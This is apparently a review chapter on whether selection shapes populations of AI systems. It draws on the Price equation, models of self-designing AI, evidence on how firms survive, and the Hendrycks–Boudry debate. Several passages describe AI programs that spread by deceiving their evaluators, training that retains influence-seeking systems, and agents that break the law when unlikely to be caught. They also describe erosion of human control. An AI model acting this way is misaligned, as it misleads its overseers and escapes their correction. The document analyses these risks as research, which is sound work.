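If agents with a trait start at 1% of the population and are copied at the same rate as the rest, their share stays at 1% however much the population grows. In a real population, chance would change the shares. If 100 equally successful agents start a population of fixed size and chance alone decides which of them leave copies, the descendants of one agent will eventually make up the whole population, and each agent has a 1 in 100 chance of being that ancestor. A takeover by one lineage is therefore weak evidence of selection unless it happens faster than chance would explain.

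Shares behave the same way if the total is fixed. In *Interactive Alignment* (2026), agents own farms and trade with one another. Farms die at a constant rate and an equal number of new ones appear, so one type can gain farms only if another loses them. The new farms go to existing owners in proportion to what they invest in expansion. A type's fitness also depends on which types it trades with, so an advantage can shrink as the type spreads. If the carriers' growth rate fell steadily from 10% when they were rare to 5% when they held half the resources, their share would level off at half.

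### The Price equation

The share calculation follows one trait that agents either have or lack. The Price equation, which the population geneticist George Price derived in the early 1970s, works for any measurable trait and separates the change due to selection from all other change.

Give each kind of agent i a share q_i, a growth factor w_i and a trait value z_i. After one round, the descendants of kind i hold a share q_i′ = q_i × w_i / w̄, and their average trait value is z_i′. As the evolutionary biologist Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, stresses, q_i′ sorts descendants by their ancestors, whatever the descendants themselves are like. The average trait value in the population changes by

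Δz̄ = Σ q_i′ z_i′ − Σ q_i z_i

Adding and subtracting Σ q_i′ z_i gives

Δz̄ = Σ (q_i′ − q_i) z_i + Σ q_i′ (z_i′ − z_i)

The sum containing q_i′ − q_i is the selection term. It measures how far the average moves because some kinds leave more descendants than others. The sum containing z_i′ − z_i is the transmission term, which measures how far descendants differ from their ancestors. Multiplying through by w̄ and using statistical notation gives the usual form:

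w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Cov(w, z) is the covariance between growth and the trait, which is positive if agents with more of the trait tend to grow faster. E(w Δz) is the average difference in the trait between descendants and their ancestors, weighted by how fast each ancestor grew.

In the example, let z be 1 for carriers and 0 for the others, so the average of z is the carriers' share. The covariance is 0.01 × 0.99 × (1.10 − 1.05) = 0.000495. Dividing by 1.0505 gives a rise in that share of 0.047 percentage points, as before. If every copy keeps the trait, the transmission term is zero.

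If 2% of the carriers' copies lose the trait each round, the selection term is still 0.047 points, but the transmission term is −0.021, so the share rises by only 0.026. As carriers become common, the population's average growth rises and their lead over it shrinks, while the rate of loss stays at 2%. Their share stops rising at 56%, where the average growth factor equals 1.10 × 0.98. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, describes such an equilibrium as a balance between selective improvement and transmission decay. If copies lose the trait more than about 4.5% of the time, it disappears, even though its carriers' resources grow twice as fast as anyone else's.

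The Price equation also applies to correlated traits. If carriers use 12 units of energy per task and the others use 10, average energy use rises from 10.02 units to about 11 after 99 rounds and then towards 12. The covariance does not show which trait causes the growth, and it would be just as large if the carriers only had richer customers. In that case, the growth rate of copies serving ordinary customers would drop to 5%. If z stands for the growth rate, that drop appears in the transmission term.

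Setting z equal to the growth factor also gives a result of the statistician Ronald Fisher. The selection term becomes the variance of the growth factors divided by their average. This is never negative, so average growth cannot fall if copies are faithful and each kind's growth factor is fixed. In the example, average growth rises from 5.05% a round towards 10%.

Frank defends the Price equation against the biologist Martin Nowak, the writer Roger Highfield and the economist Matthijs van Veelen, who dismiss it as a tautology. He agrees that it is an identity, true of any two populations with links between ancestors and descendants, and that by itself it cannot be used to track a population through many rounds. A modeller must also assume how growth factors and copying errors will behave in later rounds. The figure of 99 rounds in the example assumes that the gap stays at five points, which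 the Price equation does not guarantee.

Frank also points out that the equation can be used in reverse, to infer rules from records. An operator who knew which version descended from which, and what each held at the start and end of a year, could calculate how much of the year's change came from selection. In the neutral runs of Pilgrim and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, where parents were chosen at random, most of the rise in accuracy would count as transmission.

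### Systems that design their own successors

In the models described so far, a copy either keeps a trait or loses it. An AI system that writes its own successor could change far more in one step. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, by the neuroscientist Kenneth Harris, models that case.

Harris starts from the standard biological model, in which types multiply at their own rates and mutate into one another. Even in this model, the type with the highest growth rate need not win, because its offspring may be worse than it is. Designs can be pictured as points on a map, with growth rate as height. In the long run, a population on a peak grows at 38% of the peak's height if a typical mutation is as large as the peak is wide, and at 90% if a typical mutation is a tenth of that size. A population on a broad peak of height 1 therefore grows at 0.90 and beats one on a narrow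 peak of height 2, which grows at 0.76.

For AI, Harris replaces the map with a tree that branches forever. Each point on the tree is a possible program, with an arrow to each successor it might write and a probability for each arrow. No program leads back to an earlier one, so the population can only move outwards. The tree has room for this because the number of possible programs that fit in one terabyte has about 2.4 trillion digits.

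In this model, people do not control which successors a program writes, but they do control its fitness, which is the amount of computing power they give to its descendants. They could base fitness on how well the program does some other job, or on their own judgement after talking to it or testing its successors. A program that never produces a working successor has a fitness of zero.

These assumptions do not guarantee that fitness rises. If every program writes exactly one successor, and each is less fit than the last (1.10, 1.05, 1.00, 0.95 and so on), there are no alternatives to select among, and fitness can fall to zero. Harris grants that it seems odd for a system to design worse successors, but he notes that a temporary drop might be a necessary step towards later success.

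The lineage exponent determines the outcome of selection. It is the long-run growth factor per generation of a program's whole line of descendants. To calculate it, average the fitness of all the descendants in each generation, then take the geometric mean of those averages across generations. Suppose program A has a fitness of 1.10 but all its descendants have 1.02, while program B and all its descendants have 1.05. A's line is ahead for two generations, then falls behind in the third and never recovers. The geometric mean matters because growth compounds. A line that alternately doubles and halves has an average multiplier of 1.25, but it returns to its original size every two generations, so a line that grows by a factor of 1.05 every generation overtakes it.

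A descendant's exponent cannot exceed its ancestor's, because the ancestor's line includes the descendant's. If all the exponents exist, any program with a lower exponent than the original program has a share of the population that tends to zero, however many copies it has at first.

Harris then looks for conditions under which fitness must rise. One candidate is that every program has at least some fixed chance η of producing a successor at least as fit as itself. This guarantees only that the long-run growth factor is at least η times the highest fitness the population can reach. If the highest fitness is 1.10 and η is 5%, that minimum is 0.055, so the population could still shrink by more than 94% every generation.

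Under a stronger condition, η-locking, every program has a chance of at least η of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and produces only locked copies. If there is also an upper limit to the fitness that programs can reach, the population's average fitness converges to that limit, and nearly all programs end up close to it.

Suppose the limit is 1.10 and η is 5%. Locked copies of a program near the limit multiply by almost 1.10 each generation. Unlocked programs lose at least 5% of their offspring to locked lines, so as a group they multiply by at most 1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045. Both they and locked copies with a fitness of 1.05 grow more slowly than the locked copies near the limit, so their shares fall towards zero. As in the carriers' example, locked copies at 1.10 competing with locked copies at 1.05 take 99 rounds to grow from 1% of the population to half.

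The proof fails if fitness has no upper limit, because a new program can then be so much fitter than its predecessors that its offspring vastly outnumber all the earlier locked copies. If most of those offspring have zero fitness, so does most of the population at that moment.

### Why deception spreads when it adds to fitness

Harris applies the locking theorem to a population in which the people who allocate computing power can be fooled. Each program has a capability part and a deception part. Harris assumes that the two parts contribute additively to fitness, that any capability can occur with any amount of deception, and that successors inherit changes in the two parts independently. If η-locking holds and fitness is bounded, the contributions from capability and deception both converge to their highest reachable values.

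If capability can contribute up to 1.05 and deception up to 0.05, a program can reach the limit of 1.10 only by having the most of both. A population that converges to the limit must therefore end up as deceptive as it can be. The carriers in the example could be programs that are no more capable than the others but better at impressing evaluators, and the calculation of their share would be the same. This is why Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgement.

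The independence assumptions matter a great deal. If a deceptive strategy added 0.05 to fitness but reduced capability by 0.06, programs that used it would grow more slowly than honest ones and lose share. Harris offers no evidence on how deception and capability are related in real systems. His model also leaves out communication between programs, merging of code, and any change in how programs design successors in response to rivals or people.

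Convergence of fitness also does not guarantee good results for people. The theorem concerns shares of the population, and a type of program whose share shrinks toward zero could still cause a catastrophe. Harris proves that the expected benefit to people converges to the level typical of the fittest programs, but only under the assumption that the harm possible at any level of fitness is limited.

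### What directed variation changes

Harris's model keeps the tree of designs general. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, by Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao, measures how much faster a population changes when its members learn or search for improvements.

Each member of a lineage chooses between two actions. In each generation, the same action succeeds for everybody, and only members who chose it have offspring. Members that all act alike fail together, as in *Alignment by Socialization*, so the fastest-growing lineage divides its members between the actions in proportion to how often each succeeds. Lo and Zhao suppose that the first action used to succeed 40% of the time and now succeeds 60% of the time. One lineage, with 0.01% of the population, already chooses it 60% of the time. The rest of the population still chooses it 40% of the time and therefore grows more slowly.

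They compare three mechanisms by how long the population takes to cut this lost growth to 1% of its initial level:

- **Darwinian.** Behaviour is fixed and only the shares change. This takes about 145 generations.
- **Lamarckian.** Members of the badly adapted lineage also learn, closing 10% of the remaining gap each generation, and pass on what they learned. This takes 22 generations.
- **Agent-directed.** Members also generate variants of themselves, each closing a random fraction of the gap of up to half, and an evaluator picks the best one to learn further. With one variant per generation this takes 6.2 generations, with five it takes 4.1, and with twenty about 3.7.

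Selection on its own is slow here mostly because the good behaviour starts out rare, a delay Lo and Zhao call the seed penalty. The carriers face the same delay, and would need 198 rounds to reach half of resources if they started with 0.01% instead of 1%. If no agent had the trait at the start, selection could never produce it. Learning and search can create the trait in lineages that lack it, so they do not depend on a rare seed. As those lineages improve, the difference between lineages shrinks and selection weakens.

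Learning also changes the carriers' example. Suppose that each round 10% of the other agents' copies acquire the trait, perhaps because developers redesign them. The carriers' share rises to 11% after one round, passes half after 6 rounds and reaches 99% after 33. Even if the trait gave no growth advantage, their share would pass half after 7 rounds. Almost all the change is now in the transmission term of the Price equation, so the spread of a resource-gaining trait among AI systems would not by itself show that selection was responsible. But the division between selection and transmission depends partly on how the modeller counts ancestry. Frank's definitions allow a descendant to have more than one ancestor, and if a modeller counts a redesigned agent as partly descended from the agent it imitates, some of the change moves back into the selection term.

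A lineage can also use resources for search. In Lo and Zhao's model, every extra variant speeds up adaptation, so an agent that tries to adapt as fast as possible regardless of cost will generate as many variants as its resources allow. An agent that minimises total cost stops earlier. In their example, if each variant costs 5% as much as a generation of learning, total cost is lowest with five variants.

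Faster change is an advantage only if the evaluator has the right target. If the target is wrong, the searching lineage converges on the wrong behaviour while its measured performance improves as quickly as before, and extra variants only speed this up. Selection still favours the truly adapted lineage, but the correction can be very slow. If the evaluator's target is 55% instead of 60%, the adapted lineage's logarithmic growth advantage falls from 0.081 to about 0.005 per generation, and the time it needs to grow from a 0.01% share to half rises from about 114 generations to about 1,800.

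### Forces that hold a growth advantage back

An operator can offset selection without changing the agents. Suppose carriers are always one in a hundred agents, and after every round the operator takes 5% of each agent's resources and divides the total equally among all the agents. The carriers' resources still grow by 10% a round before the levy, but their share of all resources never rises above 6.4%.

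People can also favour the slower-growing agents. Suppose the carriers reinvest everything they earn, while the others use 4.5% of what they could have reinvested to provide a service to people, which reduces their growth factor from 1.10 to 1.05. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model this choice and call the helpful behaviour aligned, though no agent in the model reasons about people's welfare. They prove that if people support both kinds of agent equally, selection favours zero alignment. This holds even if the service makes people richer and better able to support AI, because agents that provide no service benefit just as much from that support.

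The result changes if people reward the agents that helped. If people always identify these agents correctly, a reward equal to 4.5% of an agent's normal yield offsets what they lose by helping, and a larger one makes them grow faster. If people are right only 75% of the time, the reward has to be twice as large to have the same effect, because much of it goes to agents that did not help.

A lineage may gain from helping people even without such rewards. Lo and Zhao consider shocks, such as a failure of shared infrastructure, that hit every instance of a lineage at once, after which people restore some of them. Suppose a shock comes in 2% of generations, people restore only the instances that helped them, and no lineage can recover by itself. A lineage then grows fastest in the long run if 44% of its instances help people (2% divided by 4.5%), because people can restore the lineage from those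 instances after a shock. The benefit disappears if people identify the helpful instances less than about 76% of the time. Even with perfect identification, it disappears once a lineage can restore itself about 45% as fully as people could.

### What the models take as given

The carriers reach half because, in the example, copies inherit a difference in growth, a rule turns resources into copies, and nothing evens out the gains. These premises of the selection argument are built into the example, so the calculation cannot show that real AI systems meet them.

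A type's growth depends on the rule linking resources to copies. An AI product might earn its owner far more than its rivals earn, but if the owner pays the extra out to shareholders, the product runs no more copies and its share of computing power stays at 1%. If half the extra goes into running more copies, growth is 7.5% and the carriers need 196 rounds. In *Interactive Alignment*, too, the number of new farms depends on how much owners invest in expansion, so a type that earned well but invested nothing would gain none.

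None of these papers estimates the growth rates of AI systems in use. Harris's theorems describe what happens in the limit but not how long it takes to approach it. Lo and Zhao's figures of 145, 22 and 6.2 generations come from 200,000 simulated histories, with growth advantages and learning rates that they chose to illustrate the theory.

The time this takes also depends on the length of a round. If an operator reallocates computing power every day, 99 rounds take a little over three months. Lo and Zhao count a generation as one cycle of training and deployment, which they estimate takes three months to a year, so 99 generations would take between 25 and 99 years. The carriers' advantage would have to last that whole time. If it disappeared after 20 rounds, their share of resources would stop growing at 2.5%.

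## Evidence from firms on selection without deliberate maximising

Economists have records of which firms grew and which closed, whereas the models of AI populations had to assume growth rates. Since 1950, economists have argued about whether a market could look as if every firm maximised its profit when no firm did.

### Survival without foresight

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, started from the fact that managers can't foresee the results of their decisions. One plan may offer a higher average profit than another but a greater risk of heavy loss, and the aim of maximising profit doesn't determine which to choose. Alchian therefore set managers' reasoning aside and looked at which firms survive in the market. Firms survive if they make a profit and disappear if they make losses, whatever their managers were thinking. To survive, a firm only has to do better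 than its actual rivals, and it may do so by luck.

"Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory" (Alchian, 1950) describes thousands of travellers who set out from Chicago on roads they choose at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An observer who knows which road it is can predict where people will still be travelling later, although the travellers don't know. If someone moves the petrol to another road, the travellers stranded there can start again, so the pattern of travel changes even though no traveller has changed roads.

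Alchian applied the same reasoning to wages. Suppose firm A needs 10 hours of labour and $50 of machinery to make one unit, while firm B needs 5 hours and $110. At $10 an hour, a unit costs A $150 and B $160. At $15 an hour, the unit costs A $200 and B $185. If the product sells for $190, A loses money and eventually closes. The industry now uses less labour per unit, yet both managers could truthfully tell a researcher that the wage rise had not changed how they made the product. Alchian concluded that questionnaires of this kind could not test the economic theory of wages and employment. Similarly, an auditor who examined every AI system in a population and found no interest in resources could not conclude that the population's use of resources would stay level.

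A firm's long survival is also poor evidence of skill. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss a coin once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the two players are level again. Alchian estimated that about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and the standard formula gives about 80 of the million pairs. Someone who met only the 80 players who had been ahead for ten years might take them for experts. To interpret a firm's survival, a researcher needs to know how many firms started and what risks they took.

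### From profitable to "as if maximising"

The economist Milton Friedman drew a stronger conclusion in 1953. He argued that firms behave as if they knew their costs and the demand for their products and chose the most profitable course, much as an expert billiard player makes shots as if he had solved the equations of motion. Selection was one of his reasons. Whether a firm acts from habit or by chance, it will prosper and gain resources to expand if its behaviour happens to match that of a well-informed maximiser. Otherwise it will tend to lose resources and can survive only with money from outside. He gave more weight to another reason, that the theory's predictions had repeatedly survived comparison with the facts.

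Selection alone is not enough to establish Friedman's conclusion that firms behave as if they were maximising returns. Suppose three firms earn returns of 2%, 3% and 4%, and an untried method would earn 12%. All three survive, and the third grows fastest, but none behaves like a maximiser. Alchian wrote that selection works on the actions firms actually try, and that an economist who expects them to converge on the best possible action "may be pushing his luck too far". According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), evolutionary economists hail his article for reviving their approach, while mainstream economists value it as a defence of profit maximisation.

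Sidney Winter, an economist who took up the argument in the 1960s, asked what conditions selection would need to produce Friedman's result. One is that firms keep doing whatever made them profitable. Suppose every firm picks its method each year by tossing a coin, and the good method brings 10% growth while the bad one brings 5%. Firms with the good method end the year with 51% of the industry's resources. The next coin tosses return the good method's share to about 50%, so the industry never improves. Friedman had allowed for firms that act by chance, but selection can't improve the industry if firms choose their methods at random again each year. Another condition is that profitable firms reinvest their earnings, as the agents in the models of selection did.

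Conditions must also stay the same for long enough. If the carriers in the earlier share calculation keep their lead for only 50 rounds, and conditions then change to give their rivals the same lead for 50 rounds, the carriers' share rises from 1% to about 9% and falls back to 1%. Alchian's travellers who had run out of petrol could continue when it reached their road, but a bankrupt firm is no longer there to benefit from new conditions that would have suited it.

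Selection also acts only on behaviour that past conditions have brought out. Two firms may act identically while energy is cheap, although only one would cut its use if the price tripled. Years of cheap energy favour neither firm, so the survivors may cope badly with the first price shock. Similarly, when operators choose which AI systems to copy, they don't select for behaviour in situations that haven't yet arisen.

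Richard Nelson and Winter built these objections into a theory in their 1982 book *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*. Firms in it follow routines, which are established ways of setting prices, hiring staff or choosing research projects. Routines persist from year to year, so they play the role that genes play in biology. They change slowly because much of a firm's skill lies in habits that nobody has written down. Firms search for better routines mainly when profits disappoint them, and they copy their rivals imperfectly.

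Alchian matched imitation, innovation and positive profits with heredity, mutation and natural selection. He expected firms to copy the features that successful firms share, and used this to explain conventional price mark-ups and "proper" advertising budgets. The copied features need not have caused the success. If the best-selling AI assistants all happened to use a lot of computing power, rival developers might copy that too.

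### Order that comes from rules

A market can also look rational for reasons that have nothing to do with survival. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* describes a model that the economist Gary Becker proposed in 1962, in which consumers choose at random among all the combinations of goods that use up their income. A consumer with $100 can buy up to 20 loaves of bread at $5 each, and will buy 10 on average. If the price rises to $10, she can buy at most 10 and will buy 5 on average. Peck (2006) derives a formula for average demand in this case, which is half of income divided by price. A rational consumer who always chose to spend half her income on bread would buy the same amount. Someone who saw only the totals could therefore describe a crowd of random buyers as one rational buyer.

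The economist Israel Kirzner objected that Becker had not got rid of rationality. Langlois (2009) explains in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction* that Becker's consumers take prices as given. The model therefore needs something outside it to set them.

Gode and Sunder ran a more demanding test in 1993. They held double auctions, in which buyers and sellers can call out prices at any time and a trade takes place when a bid meets an offer. Computer programs replaced human traders and named prices at random. Gode and Sunder called them "zero-intelligence" traders because they did not seek profit, observe, remember or learn. In one version, buyers could not bid more than the item was worth to them and sellers could not ask for less than their cost. The other version had no such limit. With the limit, efficiency, meaning the total gain from trade as a share of the largest possible gain,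 came close to 100%.

A small example shows how the limit helps. One buyer values an item at $100 and another at $60, while one seller has a cost of $20 and another a cost of $80. The largest possible total gain is $80, which requires the $100 buyer to trade with the $20 seller and the other two to stay out. Random pairs of buyers and sellers meet repeatedly, each trader naming a new random price between $0 and $100. Without limits, all four eventually trade, and their gains total $60 whoever trades with whom, so efficiency is 75%. With limits, traders can't name prices that would lose them money, so the $60 buyer can never trade with the $80 seller. The $100 buyer and the $20 seller then trade first 60% of the time, and average efficiency rises to 90%.

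None of this involves selection, because nobody removes or copies any of the four traders. A longer run would therefore not make them any better. The gain comes entirely from the limit on prices and the rules of the auction.

The result also depends on those rules. In the original experiment, every trade cancelled all outstanding bids and offers, so the traders kept drawing new prices. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* removes that rule and finds that the limit is no longer enough for an efficient market. In the small example, if each trader names one price and sticks to it, no trade happens 54% of the time. Learning made the market much more efficient without the cancellation rule and slightly less efficient with it.

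The limit is hard to attribute to the market, since an ordinary auction doesn't stop a buyer from paying too much. Selection could have a similar effect if traders who overpaid ran out of money and left, but Gode and Sunder imposed the limit directly.

Rules could move resources among AI systems in the same way. If a platform automatically gives more servers to any system that is busy, computing use can rise in a population whose members never change. An investigator could check for this by stopping all copying but leaving the rule in place. If computing use still rises, selection is not needed to explain it.

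### Which plants survive

Research on factories tests more directly what selection among businesses rewards. For a long time economists measured a plant's productivity by its revenue, because few records include prices. Suppose two plants use the same inputs. One makes 100 crates and sells them at $9 each, and the other makes 90 and sells them at $11. The first is more efficient, but the second looks more productive when measured by revenue, because it earns $990 and the first earns $900.

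Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency*, separated the effects of efficiency and demand on plant survival by studying industries whose plants report both quantities and prices. They used US census data from 1977 to 1997 on eleven products that differ little from one plant to another, such as ready-mixed concrete and block ice. Plants with high physical productivity (output per unit of input) tended to charge lower prices, and plants with high revenue productivity tended to charge higher ones. Efficiency and strong demand each helped a plant survive, but demand mattered more. Studies based on revenue had understated both effects because efficiency and demand have opposite relations to price.

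So selection among these plants favoured profitability, which depends only partly on how well a plant makes its product. The study shows which plants lasted, which is enough for Alchian's argument. It doesn't show whether the owners were trying to maximise profit, though most of them probably wanted to make money.

The same economists found that young plants are about as efficient as established ones but face much weaker demand, and that the gap in demand closes very slowly. Similarly, a new AI system that did its job better than an older one could stay small for a long time because customers already use the older one.

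Selection among plants also leaves large differences in place. Syverson (2004) found that in the average narrowly defined US manufacturing industry in 1977, a plant at the 90th percentile produced more than four times as much value added per worker or per hour worked as one at the 10th. These figures are based on revenue, so they include differences in price, and some of the gap reflects how much machinery each plant has. Data from a single year also can't show how long the weaker plants will last. Still, strong and rapid selection would leave few plants so far behind unless new ones kept replacing them. *Firm Dynamics and Productivity* describes two common findings: productivity gaps are wide, and more productive firms are more likely to survive and grow.

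The speed of selection depends on how much faster the more productive plants grow, not on the size of their productivity lead. Suppose these plants start with half of an industry's capacity and grow by 4% a year, while the rest grow by 2%. The more productive plants will need 113 years to reach 90% of capacity. Their lead is unlikely to last that long, because studies typically find that a plant keeps 60% to 80% of its productivity lead from one year to the next. If the lead kept shrinking at that rate, between 8% and 33% of it would remain after five years.

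### What carries over to AI systems

For an AI system, the closest parallel to a plant's physical productivity is the number of tasks it does well with a given amount of computing power, and the parallel to revenue is what customers pay for its work. The assistants that suggest a further paid task, for example, earn more without doing the original task any better. A developer who ranked systems by revenue per server would count these suggestions as an improvement, even if no customer wanted them. Comparing price, volume and quality separately, as Foster and colleagues did for concrete and ice, would help to distinguish higher revenue from higher productivity.

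Selection could be much faster among AI systems than among factories, because building a factory takes years, while an operator with spare computing power can quickly start another copy of a model. But the number of customers doesn't grow that fast, and weak demand held back new factories even when they were efficient.

AI systems can also be copied far more faithfully than firms. A firm that imitates a rival sees the rival's prices and products, but little of how it works inside. A developer can copy a model's files exactly, including any advantage that lies in the system itself. But exact copying produces no new variants. Alchian noted that clumsy imitators sometimes stumble on something better; with exact copies, developers and AI systems that modify models have to supply that variation.

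Ownership of the gains weakens the comparison in the other direction. A profitable firm can spend its profit on its own growth. An assistant's earnings belong to its operator, who may spend them on something else. The operator may also keep a loss-making assistant for years because it attracts customers to other products. Profit therefore affects the assistant's survival only as far as it influences the operator's decision. The trading agents in *Economy of Minds* are more like firms in this respect, because they hold their own wealth. AI developers are firms, so the evidence from plants applies most directly to competition among them.

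## The dispute over whether AI development is natural selection

People decide which AI systems to train, buy, copy and retire, much as customers and owners do much of the selecting in markets. Some researchers argue that AI development still counts as natural selection and will tend to produce selfish systems. Others reply that it is closer to dog breeding. Both sides accept many of the same facts, so much of the dispute is about what people's choices will favour.

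### Three earlier warnings

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom imagined a population of minds that can copy themselves but spend some of their resources on things people value for their own sake, such as play and art. Minds that drop these activities can put everything into growth, so they eventually outnumber the rest, even if they start out rare. Bostrom thought that preventing this would take a "singleton", a single decision-making body at the highest level that could limit competition.

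In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano connected selection with instrumental reasoning. Training searches through many possible systems and keeps those that score well. A system that wants influence has a good reason to score well, so training may keep it even though nobody wanted it. Christiano also described a slower failure, in which AI gets better at whatever people can measure while the things they care about are lost.

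In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes a world with many powerful actors, where companies automate their management one after another and trade more and more with each other. Their combined demand for resources eventually leaves too little for people, though no company intends this. Critch calls such a pattern a "robust agent-agnostic process", because replacing any one participant would not stop it. This separates his case from pure selection, where the participants' traits matter, and makes it more like Gode and Sunder's auction, where the rules largely determined the outcome.

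### Hendrycks's case for selfish AI

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made the fullest case that natural selection will shape AI. He argues that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: there are many AI systems and they differ, developers retain and copy some of their features, and some variants spread more successfully than others. He concludes that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development. He adds that because selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, the most influential AI agents will probably have little regard for people.

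He illustrates this with a hypothetical story. Companies give their AI agents different goals and different limits. One company tells its agent never to break the law, while a less responsible one tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. The second agent has more options, so it does better whenever a profitable offence is likely to go unnoticed. Meanwhile, companies remove human checks to save money. If an AI has run targeted advertising for a year without needing correction, its owner may let it design whole campaigns. Later the owner gives it access to bank accounts, control over other AIs, and the power to hire and fire. Companies that are slower to hand over control lose ground to their competitors.

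An agent with more options does at least as well as a more limited one only if it judges correctly when to use them. Suppose an offence brings in $10,000 and carries a fine of $100,000. If the chance of being caught is 5%, the offence gains $5,000 on average. If the agent believes this but the real chance is 15%, it loses $5,000 on average. A company that has to pay the fines might well prefer an agent that never breaks the law. Looser limits therefore give an advantage mainly where detection is rare or penalties are small.

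Helpful behaviour can also evolve, as when animals help their relatives or partners who return the favour. Hendrycks doesn't expect these mechanisms to protect people from AI systems far more advanced than today's, because people are not their kin and would have little to offer them in return. People could still favour helpful systems by directing support to them, as in Lo and Zhao's model.

Hendrycks also expects selection among AIs to be fast, because millions or billions of AI generations could pass within a human lifetime. He argues that even if some developers build altruistic systems, others will build less altruistic ones that outcompete them. That outcome depends on whether customers, regulators and other developers let the less altruistic systems grow.

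### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a more cautious version of the argument in the journal *PNAS*. According to the abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, AI becomes evolvable when its components, learning rules and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. They think this may happen soon. The distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios comes from their paper, where they use it to ask who controls reproduction.

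Most of the paper's examples from current AI development are on the breeder side. Developers already generate variants of system prompts or whole models, test them, and keep the best. For the ecosystem side, the paper cites Tierra, a digital world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry has been the main critic of the paper by Müller and colleagues. His *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* addresses their claim that some advanced techniques are "edging closer" to an ecosystem. Their leading example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, tests that version and decides whether to keep it. Müller and colleagues see this as open-ended evolution because the agents' coding ability also helps them improve their own code. Boudry replies that the agents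 reproduce according to their scores on two sets of programming tasks that people chose. He is right that people set the criteria, but the designers can still lose track of the variants, because they see an agent's score and may know little about how the agent got it.

Müller and colleagues also doubt that the history of animal breeding is reassuring. Breeders changed the colour of an animal's fur or the taste of its milk, which did not make the animal harder to control. People will select AI for greater cognitive capacity, which could close the cognitive gap that lets people stay in control.

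Boudry answers with the example of chess computers, which developers have improved for decades. They now play far better than any grandmaster and are no harder to control, so a system can become much better at a task without starting to resist its owners. But a chess program needs only a board position and computing time. An agent that runs a business needs to spend money, negotiate and get access to other people's systems, and those skills would also help it avoid its owner's control. The chess example is therefore weak evidence about what happens when people select for the ability to earn money.

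### Degrees of natural selection

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but object that a process can meet these minimum conditions and still be very unlike the evolution of animals. They use Godfrey-Smith's idea of a Darwinian space, which places evolving populations along several dimensions, including how accurately individuals copy themselves, how smoothly small changes alter success, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Typical animals and plants are central cases. Empires are marginal because they grow at different rates without clearly reproducing, and most computer viruses are marginal because they spread but do not mutate.

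AI development differs from the central cases of natural selection. Useful ideas pass between unrelated lineages, as when one company adopts another's method, so the systems' ancestry does not form a simple branching tree. Developers also make large changes at once, while animals mostly evolve through small variations. Boudry and Friederich give most weight to a third difference, foresight. Engineers partly understand their systems and can predict what a change will do, whereas mutations occur regardless of whether they are useful. Boudry and Friederich argue that a process is less Darwinian the more intelligent agents direct it, and they apply this to AI systems that improve themselves as well as to human engineers.

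Some of these differences may make the process faster without making it safer. The evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks, in Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, compares the exchange of code among AI systems with how bacteria become resistant to antibiotics. Bacteria can pick up resistance genes that quite different lineages have already evolved, instead of waiting for the right mutation. Szathmáry's institution, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, likewise stresses that evolvable AI could inherit acquired traits and improve by design. Steels finds its potential speed "deeply alarming". Harris agrees with Boudry and Friederich that the evolution of self-designing AIs will probably differ radically from that of organisms, but in his model deception can still spread among programs even though people decide how much computing power each one gets.

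Some marginal cases of natural selection have involved large transfers of resources. Empires took land and wealth from their neighbours, although they are poor examples of Darwinian populations. In the earlier share calculation, the carriers could reach half of all resources without small mutations, clear lines of descent or a lack of foresight.

Boudry and Friederich's argument is more convincing against Hendrycks's claim about selfish drives. Animal drives such as hunger developed through many rounds of selection for survival, each building on the last. If developers redesign a system every few months and choose it for other qualities, a survival drive has much less chance to form that way.

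### Domestication with many breeders

Boudry and Friederich suggest that domestication is the best comparison for AI today. According to an article at Human Progress, the usual criterion is that an animal is domesticated if people control its reproduction and feral if it has escaped that control. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most roam freely. Breeders usually select strongly against aggression, and people often kill a dog that attacks someone, or at least prevent it from breeding. But the result depends on what breeders want, as with fighting dogs.

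Boudry condensed his case into a letter, *Domesticated, not feral*, published in *PNAS* in July 2026. He thinks that companies, regulators and consumers all push AI towards obedience and helpfulness. If a model behaves deceptively, its developer retrains it, so deception has so far reduced a model's chances of spreading. He also cites Will Rinehart's observation that newer models score better on tests of alignment (whether a system behaves as people intend). These scores show that developers select for good test results, but they are weaker evidence of how models behave in situations the tests leave out.

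Müller and colleagues object that nobody controls this breeding centrally. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose files are public. A firm may select for docility, but a platform that uses the firm's model may then select for engagement or the ability to get past content filters, and a hostile government may select for skill in attacking computers. Each later round of selection can undo some of the docility the firm selected for.

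Boudry accepts that this can happen, but he doesn't think having many selectors turns breeding into blind selection. Medieval farmers produced crop varieties through many separate, uncoordinated decisions. He adds that varied preferences should make it less likely that all AI systems converge on one selfish type, just as different breeders produced different kinds of dogs. Systems that keep users hooked could still do serious harm, and he compares them to cigarettes, which tobacco companies designed to be addictive. He attributes that harm to the companies' pursuit of profit.

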